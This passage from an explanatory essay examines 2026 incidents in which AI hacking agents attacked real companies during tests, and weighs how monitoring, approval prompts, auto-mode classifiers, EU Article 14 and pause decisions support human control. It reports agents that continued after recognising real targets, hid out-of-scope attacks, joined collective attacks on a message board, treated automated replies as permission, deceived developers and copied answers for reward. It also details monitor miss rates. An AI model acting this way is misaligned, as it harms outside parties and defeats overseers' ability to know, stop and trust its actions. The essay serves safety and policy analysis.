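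OpenAI calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Although the combination may have been rare, by July the company had already seen agents use this service to get out. The repair closed particular routes but left the agents connected to a complex service they had already compromised.

In the Irregular tests, the models could reach the internet without breaking through any barrier. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test machines connected, and neither firm knew. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access. This was false and may have made things worse, because the models took real companies for part of the exercise. Hiring the same outside tester also gave two competing AI companies a shared weakness, since Irregular's environment caused problems for both.

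The institute allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. But no agent tried to, so the runs don't show how strong the sandbox was. According to OpenAI, the agents' instructions listed the networks they were allowed to attack and some systems that were off limits, but didn't explain what they were allowed to do on the open internet. The institute says it had once judged this risk acceptable and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

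### Why nobody stopped them sooner

None of these tests had working monitoring designed to watch the agents as they acted. The institute did best, because its general security monitoring detected odd traffic and staff ended every run within an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

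Part of OpenAI's problem was how people responded to an alert. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the hacking test and the agents' message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. When the service crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

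On July 19, an alert about separate activity on its own systems finally led OpenAI to the intrusion. Investigators then found credentials that matched those Hugging Face had reported stolen. OpenAI has since installed monitoring that scans the reasoning models write out as they work, and says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but the June alert didn't prevent the breach despite coming two weeks before it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

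### The safeguard that stayed on

Safety training was active in Anthropic's tests. GPT-5.6 Sol also kept its safety training in the Hugging Face case, although its filters were off. These incidents therefore test one kind of guardrail, the limits a model learns in training.

The models' own judgment was a poor safeguard. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and it continued anyway. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's research model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but by then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company. Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models, but rightly warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish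 one.

At Hugging Face, the agents described the attack in their reasoning as out of scope and unethical, but joined it anyway. Of the 533 agents active on their message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent quickly took part. Agents that share a model and a message board can't be expected to act as independent checks on one another.

OpenAI also found that training had sometimes taught agents the wrong behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for a correct answer. During one training run, the research model increasingly tried to probe systems outside its task.

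### Human error or agents that overreach?

Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model to pursue what its developers intended. There is a good case for this view, because the models were given a false description of their surroundings and told to break in, and they mostly used basic techniques. Willison (2026), a software developer, likewise emphasizes the role of people when he writes that the institute "accidentally attacked other companies".

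A bad setup doesn't fully explain what the agents did. Opus 4.7 kept going after it learned that its target was real. The Hugging Face agents had clear instructions to use one specified weakness and a warning that any other approach would fail the test, but they broke this rule and spent days trying to hide it. Anthropic also concedes that a human who went to as much trouble as Mythos 5 did to publish its package, including trying to obtain a phone number, would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise.

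In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. It also occurs outside hacking tests. In May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete from linked files that the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to break through the shared service to reach them but failed.

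That spreadsheet task was impossible because of a mistake in its setup, and impossible tasks were also prominent in the Hugging Face case. No model has solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Human error and overreach therefore combined, as agents kept looking for prohibited solutions when people set tasks that had no permitted one.

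The institute's runs only partly fit this account. Some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no solution within its limits, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. Unsanctioned action also varied by model, occurring in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 percent), one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. These rates are rough because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

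### The same test with three models

A fairer way to separate the explanations is to hold the setup constant and change the model. The institute did this before the release of GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation that touched no live systems and with the cyber filters off. Help Net Security reports how often each model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test:

| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
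|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra attacked the software supply chain by tampering with code that other people would install. It also created fake identities to deceive developers. Even after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally carried out a complete attack.

A faulty setup can't explain why Astra did this more than four times as often as Sol. The figures show that the same isolation failure has become more dangerous, but they don't prove that Astra is more inclined to overstep, because a stronger model may finish attacks that a weaker one would attempt and abandon.

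Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, but it only works as a safeguard if a person answers.

OpenAI's own test produced the opposite ranking. Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results can be true if Astra stays within limits in situations like OpenAI's test but not in others. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a note to the model's system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

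The institute acknowledges that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently. The test ran with the filters off, so the 29.2 percent isn't an estimate of what customers would see. The institute notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but it thinks sandboxes and monitoring may be needed too. It also thinks both could become less reliable as models improve.

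By December the institute was running its hardest network test with the internet off. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the simulated company in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Another configuration mistake, in a router, let the models start further inside the network than the institute intended. This affected the test's realism, but the models had no internet connection through which to reach a real company.

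## Do these measures keep people in control?

Human control consists of several abilities, and people can have some without the others. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had chosen the agents' task and could have shut them down at any time, but that wasn't enough to control them because nobody at the company knew about the break-in for days.

| Ability | What supports it | What adds little |
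|---|---|---|
| Setting the system's purpose | A clearly stated task, narrow tools | Filters, sandboxes |
| Knowing what it does | Logs and live monitoring, if somebody acts on them | Refusal training, permission limits |
| Stopping it | Action monitors, sandboxes, credentials that staff can withdraw | Red-team tests |
| Undoing the result | Backups, trial runs, limits on what can leave the system | Filters, logs |
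| Deciding whether to run it at all | Capability tests and red-team tests, with authority to act on them | Anything that works only once the system is running |

### What each safeguard contributes

A filter can block a forbidden answer, but it doesn't show what goal the system is pursuing. Suppose the shop tells its assistant to reduce the number of open complaints, and the assistant starts closing complaints without solving them. Its messages are polite and harmless, so a filter has nothing to block. Permission limits don't help either, because the job requires permission to close complaints. ETSI requires developers or operators to document the problem they want a system to solve, which at least gives a reviewer something to compare with the system's behaviour.

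Some evidence suggests that people still set the purpose. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. But agents can still do harm in how they pursue an assigned task, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. People are also giving less detailed direction in some work. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

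The same report describes how Anthropic keeps track of its agents. One monitor checks every action before it happens. Another reviews their activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. That may be a sensible use of staff time, but people mostly learn about the problems the monitors can detect.

Stopping an agent is easier to arrange. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision goes back to the user. If no user is present, the program shuts the agent down. However, an agent can leave behind things that continue after it stops, such as a scheduled job. Shutting down Mythos 5 would not have removed the malicious package it had already uploaded to a public registry.

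Undoing the damage can be impossible. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system that showed a coding agent what it had changed after each command and left the agent to reverse any mistakes. In 102 tasks where a harmless-looking tool secretly destroyed files, the agent reversed changes in 66, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. Even a perfect rollback restores only local files and can't recall a password that a program has already sent. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state, but doesn't require it.

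### What Article 14 and ETSI ask for

Companies and legislators often respond to worries about control by having a person approve or supervise what the system does. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems, from the same delayed dates as Article 15. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place.

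The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

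For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can do a great deal of harm.

Article 14 addresses every ability in the table except setting the purpose, which it leaves to the provider. But it only requires the provider to enable people to oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", and doesn't specify how many errors those people have to catch.

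Most of ETSI's Principle 4, "Enable human responsibility for AI systems", is weaker because it only recommends that designers make oversight possible and outputs easy for the responsible people to assess. But it does require a company that counts human oversight as a risk control to "design, develop, verify and maintain" technical measures that reduce the risk through that oversight. An assessor who read "verify" strictly could ask the company to mix some dangerous requests in with ordinary ones and count how many of the dangerous ones its reviewers stop.

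### People who approve almost everything

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, which creates a false sense of security and helps agencies and vendors avoid accountability, since there is always a person to blame.

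Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias and gives providers and deployers unequal responsibility for reducing it. Awareness may not help much, because a reviewer who knows about the bias can still be tired after two hundred requests.

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. The figure had risen to 97 percent by the time Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether, which is stronger evidence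 that people weren't reviewing each action.

Anthropic also measured carelessness directly by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replacing one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

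The testers caught much less after many requests, which is what approval fatigue would produce. Developers protecting a real database might do better, since the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also benefits when customers let Claude run longer without interruption, but neither objection explains the decline.

To support the result, Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because people who choose auto mode may do different work, and a model graded the harm.

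Even a reviewer who isn't fatigued and reads every request carefully may lack the information to judge it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard command that clears old build files. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the same command can remove leftovers in one project and the source code in another. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

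### Thirty thousand agents

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Suppose each of them asked a person for permission once an hour:

30,000 agents × 24 hours = 720,000 requests a day

720,000 requests × 30 seconds = 6,000 hours of review a day

That would take 750 people working eight hours each, and agents act far more often than once an hour. Anthropic's monitor analysed more than 1 billion decisions in August, or over 30 million a day. Spending 30 seconds reviewing each decision would take about 270,000 hours a day.

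People could review only actions that are irreversible or high-stakes, but whether this works depends on how well software can identify those actions. Claude Code's auto mode automatically allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because developers can usually review and reverse them later. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier, which has a fast first stage and a slower second one, like Anthropic's newer jailbreak filters.

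On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent, measured on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions.

These rates can be applied to the 720,000 daily requests. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 is dangerous (an invented figure), which makes 72 a day:

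| Who decides | Requests flagged or reviewed | Time for people to review them | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People as attentive as the paid testers | 720,000 | 6,000 hours | 62 |
| First stage only | about 61,000 | 510 hours | 5 |
| Both stages | about 2,900 | 25 hours | 12 |

The last two rows assume that nobody overrules a correct block. If the 60 dangerous actions flagged by both stages went to people who caught only 13.6 percent of them, about 52 would go ahead. So it is safer to block a flagged action and have the agent look for another way, as auto mode normally does. Still, reviewers would probably pay more attention if 1 request in 50 were dangerous than if 1 in 10,000 were. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, so people do say no when they are asked less often and the question is easier to understand.

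The 17 percent miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected cases in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample also leaves out anything that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

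Auto mode did worse in an independent test by Wu and colleagues, where 62.7 percent of the tasks with hidden traps ended in harm. Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox with no network connection, shows a language model what the command did, and restores the earlier state if the model flags a problem. With Caper, only 7.8 percent of the tasks ended in harm, and it wrongly blocked 1 percent of matching tasks in which the tool was safe. The comparison is limited because Wu and colleagues built the trap tasks themselves, ran auto mode with another company's model as its classifier, and didn't test Caper against attackers who know how it works. Even so, checking a command's effects is better than guessing them from its text.

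Anthropic's internal monitor blocked about 1 in 47,000 decisions in August, or roughly 700 a day. People could review that many in under six hours. But a low block rate could mean that dangerous actions are rare or that the monitor misses most of them, and the only way to tell is to measure its miss rate.

Anthropic has changed who approves Claude Code's actions by default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan as of November 12, 2026, with a few exceptions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

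### Whose control?

A guardrail enforces somebody's policy, and several groups may want different policies. Suppose the shop tells its assistant to offer a discount three times before it lets a customer cancel a subscription. If the assistant reliably complies, the guardrail keeps the shop in control and makes it harder for the customer to cancel. The model's maker also has a policy, which can override the shop's. For example, the maker's filter could block questions about overdoses from a pharmacy's customers.

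Auto mode, for example, divides this control among Anthropic, its customers and individual users. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, which determines how it interprets actions and the user's consent. Customers can specify which systems they trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. A company's administrator can set the default mode for all staff or turn auto mode off. Individual users can add their own rules, but auto mode ignores those broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even at the user's request. To carry out one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

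This arrangement is reasonable for a coding tool, and the user usually makes the final decision. But it gives no say to people who are neither customers nor users, such as the open-source maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive. ETSI's standard also gives users little say, since operators have to tell them before updating a model but don't have to ask them.

Under Green's proposal, a government agency that wanted to adopt an algorithm would first have to justify using one and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. It could go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process. This would be slow, and Green designed it for government decisions rather than commercial chatbots. But while a requirement for human approval puts the burden of proof on an employee with 30 seconds to decide, this proposal puts it on the organisation that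 wants to use the system.

### Deciding not to proceed

Deciding not to train or release a model may be the strongest form of control, because it doesn't depend on any guardrail working. AI companies made several such decisions in 2026.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the pause in reinforcement learning for models close to deployment lasted two weeks, and its largest planned run resumed on August 28. In late September, after another agent got around its network restrictions, the company announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, a judgment that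 OpenAI makes itself.

Around the same time, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a clear case of a test result changing a decision, which many red-team reports do not document. By early December, however, the UK AI Security Institute had tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so shelving one version did not halt the series for long.

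Cancelling a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from an internal test. Controlling that kind of risk depends on decisions about whether to train or test the model at all, and how to contain it.

Governments can intervene too, as the US did in June with its export controls on Fable and Mythos. But companies made most of the decisions in 2026 voluntarily, so they could reverse them without anyone's approval.

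A company can try to bind itself by promising to pause development under certain conditions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, once committed the company to pausing if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

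A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops and the others continue, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the public may be no safer. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, which would avoid this problem. Ghaffary reports that President Trump rejected new rules, while the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely.

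No such industry-wide rule was in force when Anthropic released version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos in November.
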